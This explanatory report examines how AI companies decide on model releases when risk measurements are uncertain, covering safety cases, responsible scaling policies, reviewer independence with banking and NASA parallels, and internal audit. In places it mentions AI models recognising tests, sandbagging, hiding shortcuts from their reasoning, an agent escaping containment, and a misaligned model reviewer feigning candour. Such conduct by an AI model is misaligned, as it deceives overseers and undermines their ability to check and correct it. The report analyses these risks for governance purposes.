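Larkfield's chief risk officer might receive one page from the product team reporting that the volunteer trial found no statistically significant effect, the filter stopped 93% of attacks, and 1,000 test runs produced no sabotage. All of this could be true, but the page would look the same if the testers had given up after an hour, the model had recognised the tests, or a training penalty had taught the model to leave its shortcuts out of its reasoning.

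The risk officer could not fix this by adding a safety margin to every result, because without knowing which errors are present, they would not know in which direction to correct. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while a lack of effort by the testers makes it look less capable. In OpenAI's comparison, models behaved better in real use than in the test, but a model that sandbags would behave worse in real use.

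Most of the information that would help find errors is in records that a summary leaves out. Transcripts can show cheating or a broken search tool. The training team knows whether a penalty could have affected the model's reasoning. The testers know how many attempts they made and which methods they never tried. A risk officer who can get these records and rerun a few of the tests with more time could find some of the errors before 14 May, but would probably still miss others, such as a harm that occurs once in 47,000 runs.

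## Deciding when the measurements are uncertain

Even with access to every transcript, Larkfield's chief risk officer might not know whether the new model helps novices make a virus. The company needs a rule for deciding what to do then, preferably one it wrote before anyone saw the results. There are three main kinds of rule, and companies often combine them. Under a fixed threshold, a model that reaches a set level of ability needs specified safeguards before the company goes ahead. With a safety case, the company argues that the model is acceptably safe, and reviewers accept or reject the argument. A company can also estimate the harm and the benefit, and release the model if the benefit is greater.

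| Rule | Who has to prove what | If the volunteer trial stays unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Usually, those who suspect a danger have to show that the model reached the threshold | Larkfield goes ahead |
| Safety case | The developer has to show that the model is safe enough | Larkfield waits |
| Weighing harm against benefit | Neither side; the decider uses the best available estimates | It depends on the estimates |

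### How a company can game each rule

A fixed threshold is hard to dispute when the test result is clear, but when it isn't, who gets the benefit of the doubt depends on how the threshold is worded. In October 2024, Anthropic reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough below its thresholds. For models that might underperform on purpose, OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests either working around the problem or assuming a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

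A company can stay under a threshold by testing half-heartedly or by reading its own rule narrowly, as critics accused OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex. It can also change the rule. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical hacking ability until the company had specified safeguards good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold and accepted significant costs and delays. But OpenAI also wrote that some Astra training and testing already met its new security requirements, while much of the rest stayed paused. The threshold slowed OpenAI down, though the company itself wrote the new requirements, judged what met them, and announced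 in the same month that it was rewriting the framework.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In principle, missing evidence then counts against release. A company can game this rule by choosing favorable evidence, most easily when it judges its own safety case.

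Weighing harm against benefit is the only one of the three rules that directly counts what customers lose by waiting. Suppose Larkfield's executive puts the cost of a five-week delay at $10 million and the cost of a virus attack at $100 billion. The longer trial is worth the delay if it would cut the chance of an attack by more than 1 in 10,000. The executive estimates that it would cut the chance by 1 in 30,000, which favours releasing the model now. But if that estimate could be wrong by a factor of nine, the true reduction could be as large as 1 in 3,300, which favours waiting. Someone who wants to release the model can pick a number from the lower part of the range, and nobody could show that the choice was dishonest.

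### Anthropic's move from thresholds to argument

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, made "if-then" commitments to apply stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain threshold of ability. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so it would have to pause if it couldn't build them in time.

Anthropic withdrew that unconditional promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. This version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations call for developers to make a "strong argument" that they have contained a given danger, but don't specify the exact controls. Through its Risk Reports, the policy combines something like a safety case with a weighing of harm and benefit.

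One reason for the change was the difficulty of measuring risk. Anthropic wrote that it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, because its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, but that these tests did not show the risk was high either. It supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous. More powerful models also tend to appear before such studies finish. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards despite the uncertainty, but its doubts about the risk made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act.

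Another reason was that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites RAND, a research organisation, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The main reason was Anthropic's argument that if one company paused alone, the least careful developers could end up in front.

Later events give this argument some support. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, OpenAI said that its pause in training hurt its competitive position, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other labs applied comparable standards. But OpenAI did pause, and Anthropic itself delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it said was independent of any safety incident. Companies can evidently tolerate a pause of some weeks. Neither case shows whether they could tolerate a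 pause of a year, which the old policy could have required.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which it currently defines as models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will match them or wait until it can.

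thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that this leaves out a close rival with weaker safety measures, which thezvi considers the most likely situation. The broader complaint is that Anthropic promises a strong argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is strong. A company can always convince itself if the release matters enough to it. Under the old levels, by contrast, Anthropic would have had to either do what it promised or admit that it had not. thezvi also objects that nothing in the new policy blocks a release until somebody has approved it, though the RSO does have to approve "relevant" deployments.

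Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, cited by thezvi, thinks it helps that a Risk Report cannot block anything, because people write more frankly when less depends on the result. This is plausible, since Anthropic might have resisted raising its misalignment rating to "low" in August if that had triggered a pause. But a frank report does not stop a dangerous release unless somebody acts on it.

The two sides are closer on who should judge safety. Anthropic writes that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. The two sides disagree mainly about how strictly a company should bind itself until such a body exists.

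### "Our rivals already pose this risk"

Marginal risk analysis estimates how much danger a company adds to the danger other companies' models already create. When Anthropic judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it allows itself to rely partly on its own small share of that risk. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its rivals', explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic says it will acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

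Even an accurate marginal analysis can lead to a bad result. Suppose Larkfield is one of five companies selling equally capable models with equally weak filters, and an attacker needs only one of them. If Larkfield withdraws its model, the attacker will use another, so Larkfield can truthfully say that it adds almost nothing to the risk. The other four companies can say the same, so all five keep selling, even though they could remove the entire risk by withdrawing their models together.

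The argument is also stronger for some dangers than for others. It works best for misuse, because an attacker can switch from one model to another. It works badly for a model that sabotages its own developer or breaks into another company, since an accident at Larkfield would add to any at a rival. It also fails for dangers from capabilities that no rival's model has, so the company with the most capable model has the least right to use the argument. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that companies can rarely measure their rivals' models well enough to know which case they are in.

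### Building and attacking a safety case

Safety cases come from industries where failures kill people (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Designers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for, stating the conditions in which people will use it, and defining the harm they want to prevent (Long, *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, 2026). The work starts early in development and continues until the system is retired.

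Larkfield might start from the claim that its model, used through the company's product, will not significantly help a novice make a virus. It would then split this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

- The model gives novices little help. The evidence is the volunteer trial.
- The filter stops nearly all dangerous requests. The evidence is that it stopped 56 of 60 attacks.
- Larkfield spots and bans people who keep trying. It has no evidence for this yet.

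A reviewer can challenge the evidence, for instance by finding that the model's search tool was broken during the trial. The reviewer can also accept the evidence but deny that it supports the claim, because 60 attempts by staff are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do in a month. The safeguards may fail together, as when a banned user opens a new account and reuses the prompt that worked. The argument's boundary may also be in the wrong place, since it leaves out Larkfield's own engineers, who use the model without the filter.

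Long doubts that methods from safety engineering transfer easily to advanced AI. These methods usually deal with harm from intended use, but Larkfield is worried about people who want to cause harm. They also rely on a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings, which is harder to draw around an agent that can break out of its test environment.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

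The technical part of such a case has three layers. The first is training that does not reward bad behaviour. Staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that a model could pass by cheating, and automated graders do not see the model's written reasoning. The second is containment, which teams test by having partly trained models try to break out. The third is monitoring, with records that nobody can alter, and the run pauses automatically if no one responds to a serious alert in time.

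卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how another team member then challenges the case in a dissent report, which looks for flaws and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer the report. The case goes to senior leaders, including the research lead or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check the claims. If someone later finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should start a plan to pause every affected run.

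On paper this is much stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend. It also fits the incident eight days earlier, when an agent reached the internet although its safety case assumed it couldn't. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the full guidelines a good aspirational list but doubts they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. A list of risks can leave out an important one. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

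Outsiders can also challenge a case. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research, a safety lab, is examining four claims at OpenAI. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but clean records could never fully prove it.

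Dissent reports are useful only if people feel free to write them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote that communications about the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out, according to the Associated Press.

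Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to the method itself, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. A strict reviewer would therefore reject every such case, but Westover expects commercial pressure to get models approved on loose judgement. The company would then carry on as before, with official approval. Stopping only once a dangerous model exists may also be too late, because someone could steal the methods for building it before it is deployed. Westover accepts that safety cases could also cause pauses that are too long.

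Westover prefers broad limits for now, such as barring companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old. Nobody would have to measure a model's danger to apply such a limit, but it would restrict safe models as well as dangerous ones. The objection to safety cases seems strongest for hidden misalignment, where the tests themselves are in doubt. It is weaker for a safeguard like Larkfield's filter, which a reviewer can attack directly.

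### What a second reviewer adds

OpenAI's guidelines put several people in front of the same safety case. How much each of them adds depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two equally good reviewers misses a dangerous model with probability *m*. If their errors are unrelated, both miss it with probability *m*². If they always make the same errors, the probability is *m*, and the second reviewer adds nothing. In between, where *r* is the correlation between their errors, the probability that both miss it is:

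*m*² + *r* · *m*(1 − *m*)

A second reviewer with a veto also stops some safe models. Say that Larkfield reviews 100 models, of which 5 are dangerous. Each reviewer misses 20% of the dangerous models and wrongly stops 10% of the safe ones, and the same correlation applies to both kinds of error. One reviewer alone would let through 1 dangerous model and hold back 9.5 safe ones. Adding a second reviewer, with either able to veto, has these effects:

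| Correlation (*r*) | Chance that both miss a dangerous model | Further dangerous releases prevented | Further safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.8 | 8.6 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

At a correlation of 0.5, Larkfield holds back about 11 more safe models for each dangerous release it prevents. The second reviewer is therefore worth having only if a dangerous release does more than about 11 times as much harm as a wrongful hold, even before counting the reviewer's pay. Releasing a model that could help start a pandemic easily meets that condition, but releasing one with an irritating personality might not. The ratio also depends on how common dangerous models are, and would be about 56 if only 1 in 100 were dangerous.

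The ratio is still 11 at a correlation of 0, because correlation reduces the good and the harm that the second reviewer does by the same proportion. Correlation matters once Larkfield counts the reviewer's cost. If a wrongful hold costs $10 million and the extra reviews cost $20 million in total, a dangerous release has to cost about $157 million to justify the reviews at a correlation of 0.5. At 0.9 it has to cost about $357 million, because Larkfield pays the same amount for a reviewer who rarely changes the outcome.

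Reviewers who rely on the same data and tests are more likely to make the same mistakes. If both of Larkfield's reviewers read the same one-page summary, a broken search tool will mislead both of them. A model that recognises a test will mislead everyone who relies on that test, however independent they are in other ways. Three senior leaders with vetoes may be little better than one if all of them read only the training team's safety case. A dissenter who reads the raw transcripts or runs a different test is more likely to notice something the others missed.

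Larkfield doesn't know its reviewers' error rates, and it will rarely learn that a model it held back was safe. It could roughly estimate those rates by giving both reviewers some old case files with planted flaws and comparing which flaws each missed.

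## What makes a reviewer independent

Larkfield's reviewers could find every flaw planted in an old case file and still approve a dangerous launch if the product lead sets their bonuses or can move them to another team. Their independence depends on whom they report to, how the company pays them, what budget and computing power they have, what information they can see, how much time they get, what they can stop, and who can dismiss them. A problem with any one of these may make the others ineffective.

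### Effective challenge

Independence is supposed to achieve what American bank regulators call "effective challenge". *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), often called SR 11-7, covers the mathematical models that banks use to price loans and measure risk. In it, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ask for critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed.

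A reviewer's independence depends on incentives, competence and influence. Reviewers have better incentives if they are separate from the people who built the model and if their pay rewards good criticism. They need enough technical skill to understand the model. They also need formal authority, standing in the company and support from top managers, or nobody will act on what they find.

The regulators wrote that independence should be "judged by actions and outcomes", and they did not treat separation as valuable for its own sake. They let a model's developers do some of the checking, provided that an independent person reviews that work and adds to it. They suggested that a bank show its reviewers' influence by recording cases in which it changed a model, or how it used one, because of a review. Larkfield could keep the same record for its launches. If reviews have changed nothing in 30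 launches, either the models were all fine or the company is ignoring its reviewers.

The regulators also warned banks not to rely on criticism from a model's users, because users seldom question a result that favours them. Larkfield's product lead would probably have examined the volunteer trial closely if it had shown a clear danger.

In April 2026 the regulators replaced this text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge but is looser in other ways. The quality of a review now depends on its rigour "rather than on organizational structure". A bank may use a model before anyone has validated it if the business need is urgent, users know the model's limitations and the bank adds suitable controls. Supervisors will not criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance.

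The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, even when banks use it, so AI companies can borrow the idea only by analogy. KPMG (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on both kinds of AI. A bank's reviewer can also point to records of past losses, which are hard to dismiss. Larkfield's reviewer has no such records for virus attacks, so depends more on influence.

### How a model review failed at JPMorgan

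In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in the "London Whale" case. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. In January the office went over its limit on value at risk, an estimate of the most it should lose in a day on 19 days out of 20. At the end of the month it switched to a new model, which cut the estimate roughly in half and brought the office back within its limit.

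JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office needed approval from a separate Model Review Group to use its value-at-risk model, and the group approved it. JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the man who built the model had never built one before and reported to the trader who had asked for it. Staff ran the model by copying and pasting data between spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the portfolio look less volatile than it was.

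The investigation found some evidence that the reviewers rushed because of pressure from the unit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws they could see. The reviewers had a formal veto and worked outside the trading unit, but they had too little time and standing to make use of either. A better review might not have prevented the loss, since the model did not choose the trades. But it would have left the unit over its limit, and someone senior would have had to decide what to do.

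### Do strong risk functions reduce losses?

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they recorded six facts about each bank:

- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives;
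- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

They combined the six facts into a single index, using a statistical method to set the weights from the data instead of judging for themselves which fact mattered most. They compared the index with each bank's "tail risk", the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the banks.

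Banks with a stronger risk function one year had lower tail risk the next. An increase of one standard deviation in the index of risk function strength, a fairly ordinary difference between banks, was associated with tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower, depending on the method. That would reduce the average fall on a bad day from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%. Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower tail risk during the crisis years of 2007 and 2008.

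It is less clear whether the risk officers caused this. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and promote its risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by comparing each bank with itself in other years, which removes the effect of any permanent difference in culture. But a bank that becomes more cautious after a scare might cut its risks and strengthen its risk team at the same time. Further tests suggest that such changes cannot explain the whole result, though Ellul and Yerramilli accept that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

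Other results in the study are also reasons for caution. Banks with strong risk functions seemed to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but that link faded once the researchers accounted for the unusually large holdings of the biggest banks. It is therefore unclear what the stronger risk teams did differently. Culture also seems slow to change. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk functions in later years and did not strengthen them more than other banks did.

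The most useful finding for AI companies may be that 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them did by 2008. Because every bank had one by then, the post cannot explain why some banks came through 2008 better than others. Similarly, an AI company does not show much by announcing a head of safety. A separate study of American banks in the crisis, by Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), found that banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better returns than those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. This study also cannot establish that the reporting line caused the difference.

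### Reporting line

If reviewers work for someone with a launch target, their criticism will be softened before it reaches senior management, or they will learn to soften it themselves. The usual protection is to have them report to an executive who is not responsible for research or products and who has direct access to the board.

The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, is relevant to reviewer independence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that the company had divided the team's work among senior staff in existing teams. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) includes a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the team still exists and that the leaders for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of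 safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

The two accounts agree that different people handle different dangers. In April 2025, when Joaquin Quiñonero Candela became the second head of Preparedness to leave the post in under a year, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams already shared the work (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). If the leaders do all report to Jain, they don't report through the product teams, which matters more than the team's name. Constantin worries that no single team sees all the risks together. A model that is fairly good at hacking and fairly good at working alone might not alarm either specialist, but it should alarm someone who looks at both results.

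At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer's (RSO's) reporting line matters less than the other job the RSO may hold. According to AI Productivity, the company gave the role in 2024 to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. So the person approving deployments also held a senior research post. Anthropic's July 2026 policy calls the RSO "a designated member of staff" and does not rule out a second role. Under the European code described earlier, the executive who monitors risk should have no responsibility for research or product.

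A founder who runs science has plenty of the competence and influence required by the bank regulators' test, probably more than any risk specialist Anthropic could hire. They fall short on the test's incentive requirement, because they would be judging work they had helped to plan. Larkfield could have its chief scientist advise on every review and have someone else decide whether to approve.

### Pay and equity

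A reviewer's bonus can unintentionally depend on a launch, for example if everyone at the company gets a bonus when revenue reaches a target. Owning company shares has a similar effect. The bank regulators' remedy in 2011 was to tie reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. Low pay would not solve the problem, because a junior person on a modest salary has little standing. In Ellul and Yerramilli's index, a risk officer earning nearly as much as the chief executive counts as a sign of strength.

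Anthropic's policy bars any outside organisation that reviews its Risk Reports from having a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the people doing the review and their superiors, who also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic. The policy sets no such condition for the employees who draft the reports or the executives who approve them. Such a condition would be hard to set because AI companies pay so much of their staff's income in shares. Larkfield could at least offer its reviewers cash in place of new shares and have the board's risk committee set their bonuses.

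### Budget and computing power

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. The accident investigators found that the shuttle's safety staff depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

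The investigators recommended an independent technical authority that would be responsible for the technical requirements and would alone be able to grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

A reviewer's independence depends partly on who decides what counts as an anomaly, which is easy to overlook. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. If Larkfield's engineers can reclassify four successful attacks out of 60 as normal, failures may never reach the reviewers.

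AI reviewers also need computing power, which product teams want too. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the control of future AI systems, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had at times struggled to get enough. Fortune (2024) quotes his complaint that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and reports that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August. This evidence is indirect, because Leike's team did research and did not review releases. But a reviewer who has to ask the product team for computing time can end up unable to run a five-week trial, even if nobody refuses the request. Larkfield could reserve a yearly amount for its reviewers that only the board can reduce.

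### Access to models and data

A reviewer who sees only the material the drafters selected can check their reasoning but can't tell whether they left out anything important. Larkfield's reviewers therefore need raw transcripts, a version of the model without its filters, and the right to question engineers.

Full access to the evidence behind a report may not be enough, because a reviewer also needs permission to look in places the report leaves out. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors talked to its models and rated the answers. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so no reviewer could have found the problem in the usual records. Anthropic's February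 2026 Risk Report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. The company later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its rating of the risk in February 2026 from "very low" to "low".

Access can also give a reviewer influence. Anthropic gave METR non-public material as well as its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic had judged its model's capabilities mainly from the staff survey described earlier, which covered only 16 people. After this criticism, Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published its original review next to the updated one, with an account of the differences. Bank regulators look for changes like these, although here the review changed a document about a model that was already on sale.

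### Time before launch

JPMorgan's reviewers hurried because the trading unit was waiting. AI companies launch far more often than banks replace their main risk models, so their reviewers face this pressure every few weeks or months. David Robinson helped write OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches before he resigned. Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight* reports that he objects to "iterative deployment", in which a company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards as problems appear. Part of the review then happens after launch, through customers' use of the system. Robinson wants several layers of protection in place before launch, as in aviation and nuclear power.

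OpenAI rejects his description and says that it slows down when it needs to and is expanding its work with outside evaluators. Its defenders could add that some faults appear only in real use, so more weeks of testing would not have found them. That argument is fair when the fault is flattery or laziness, which a company can correct afterwards, but poor when the fault is that a model helps with a virus.

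A minimum review period would protect reviewers better than a promise of enough time, especially if the period starts only when they have the complete file. Under that rule, if Larkfield's product team delivers its evidence a week late, the launch moves back a week. Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days, but they receive the Risk Report up to a week after the board does, and so after the executives have approved it. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's.

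### Power to stop or escalate

Reviewers who cannot stop a launch need a way to take their objections to someone more senior. Under the 2011 bank guidance, model reviewers have explicit authority to do so, and their boss should have enough stature to get problems fixed. Fortune reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until she left in 2024, often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. That works only while the executive is fair and stays at the company. A written rule, such as the temporary hold suggested for Larkfield, avoids relying on one person.

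Anthropic has a more formal channel for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously, and they can choose between the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Complaints about the RSO can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any breaches it confirms, and keep a record. The board gets a quarterly summary of all reports, including those Anthropic could not confirm, and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a serious safety risk. Anthropic may disclose such a breach to the public but does not have to.

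The policy also promises protection from retaliation, and Anthropic will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026, Anthropic added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which should help people who are unsure and don't want to accuse a colleague.

The RSO's position is also awkward here, because the RSO both receives many of these complaints and approves the decisions they may concern. The alternative routes reduce the problem, but a board member can be a company executive. In 2024 the board's contact for such reports was Daniela Amodei, who is also Anthropic's president.

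The rules are also narrow in scope. AIWI, which analysed them, stresses that they are not a complete whistleblowing policy, since Anthropic handles other misconduct and breaches of law under policies it had not published. One lapse that Anthropic disclosed from the policy's first year was a set of evaluations it finished three days late. A system based on rules suits problems like that, but it does much less for an employee who disagrees with a decision that broke no rule. Staff with general worries can suggest safety improvements in a forum, which is much weaker than a right to have a decision reconsidered.

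Publishing internal criticism would help when reviewers and executives disagree, because an executive can more easily ignore a dissenting memo that nobody outside the company will read. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model. The report included reviews by the company's own Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR.

### Protection from dismissal

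Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, had been the main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI also fired, wrote that the company had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking trade secrets, which he denies doing. The researchers' letter also claims that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

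OpenAI gives a different account in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, saying that a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a breach of trust that went beyond anything in the letter. OpenAI said that it does not fire people for raising concerns, that it had supported the three researchers' work, and that it was still completing contracts with outside assessors. It gave no details because, it said, employment matters are private.

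Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or the researchers are right. A company must be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, and people who work on safety can leak too. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, but they were judging by the company's reputation and had not seen the evidence. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, wrote that they were not the first to go in suspicious circumstances. Silicon UK reported that OpenAI had also fired two researchers with ties to its safety team in April 2024 over alleged leaks.

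If a company dismisses someone whose job is to pass information to outside investigators, and colleagues don't learn what the offence was, later reviews suffer whether or not the dismissal was justified. Sharing information in that job is always close to leaking it, so the safest course for colleagues is to tell outsiders less.

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote in 2015 that a bank's board or its risk committee should approve the removal of a chief risk officer, and that the bank should disclose the removal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Larkfield could extend this protection to everyone who reviews launches or deals with outside assessors. The company would give its reasons for a dismissal in writing, and a board committee, or an outside lawyer bound to secrecy, would examine the evidence before the dismissal took effect. The three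 researchers wrote to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies only after they had lost their jobs. If OpenAI's account is correct, an earlier check would have helped the company too, because someone other than its managers could have confirmed that account. Such checks would also make bad reviewers harder to remove.

### AI models as reviewers

AI models are appealing as reviewers because they read faster than people and can't be fired for disloyalty in the usual sense. For its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or redacted too much of what the company knew. The Next Web reports that the review took 24 minutes. The review opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and described the section it examined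 as candid and largely faithful.

The review also criticized part of the text as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also redacted an entire incident that the review rated among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less specific version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It published the report without addressing the first two in more detail, which it said would have been worth doing with more time.

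This was a real contribution, and few human reviewers could have searched so much material in an afternoon. But the model was less independent than Korbak. Anthropic trained it, wrote its instructions, chose what it could see, decided when it was finished, and could have run it again or left out the result. The model could not delay publication or take its objections to the board. It might also share the hidden faults of the models under review, and a misaligned model could make a few fair criticisms to look trustworthy while omitting the important one.

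A developer can still use its own model to find problems, but not to rule them out. If Claude points to a failed mechanism, a person can check it. If Claude finds nothing wrong, nobody can verify that without repeating much of the search. Anthropic had this problem when it used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent during the eleven months without filters. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from attack exercises, and staff read all 62 that did not, plus 30 from the exercises. A developer can learn what a model misses by reading a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. A rival's model might make different mistakes, though it would have learned from much of the same text.

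Meta has reportedly gone further by letting AI make some of the decisions. In May 2025, NPR reported that, according to internal documents, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product risks, such as harm to privacy or to young people. Previously, human reviewers had to approve an update before it reached users. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that human experts would still handle new and complicated ones, but according to the documents it was considering automation for sensitive areas, including AI safety.

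Automating easy cases could give human reviewers more time for hard ones. But the people who want to ship also fill out the form, including the answers that determine whether a case counts as easy. If Larkfield's engineer forgets to mention the broken search tool, the system has no information that would trigger a question about it.

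## Internal audit and outside assessors

A company can have an auditor check whether its reviews work. In a release review, Larkfield's staff decide whether one model is safe enough to launch on 14 May. The auditor takes no part in that decision but examines the company's process and controls, for instance whether the risk officer signs before or after launches and whether the virus filter covers everyone who uses the model. A model can be harmless even if its review was worthless, so a run of launches without an accident is weak evidence that the process works.

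People use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company makes on itself. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, uses it only for the third line, the unit that checks a company's risk management and reports to the board. Larkfield engineers who test a colleague's model are doing an internal audit only in the loose sense.

### From the audit plan to the board

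*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how an internal audit unit would work under the professional standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). The head of audit lists the company's main risks and ranks them by likelihood and impact. For each risk, the auditors trace the steps that lead to harm and identify the controls that should stop them. If the risk is a cyberattack carried out with the company's model, the controls include hacking tests, the filter, monitoring after launch and the decision to release.

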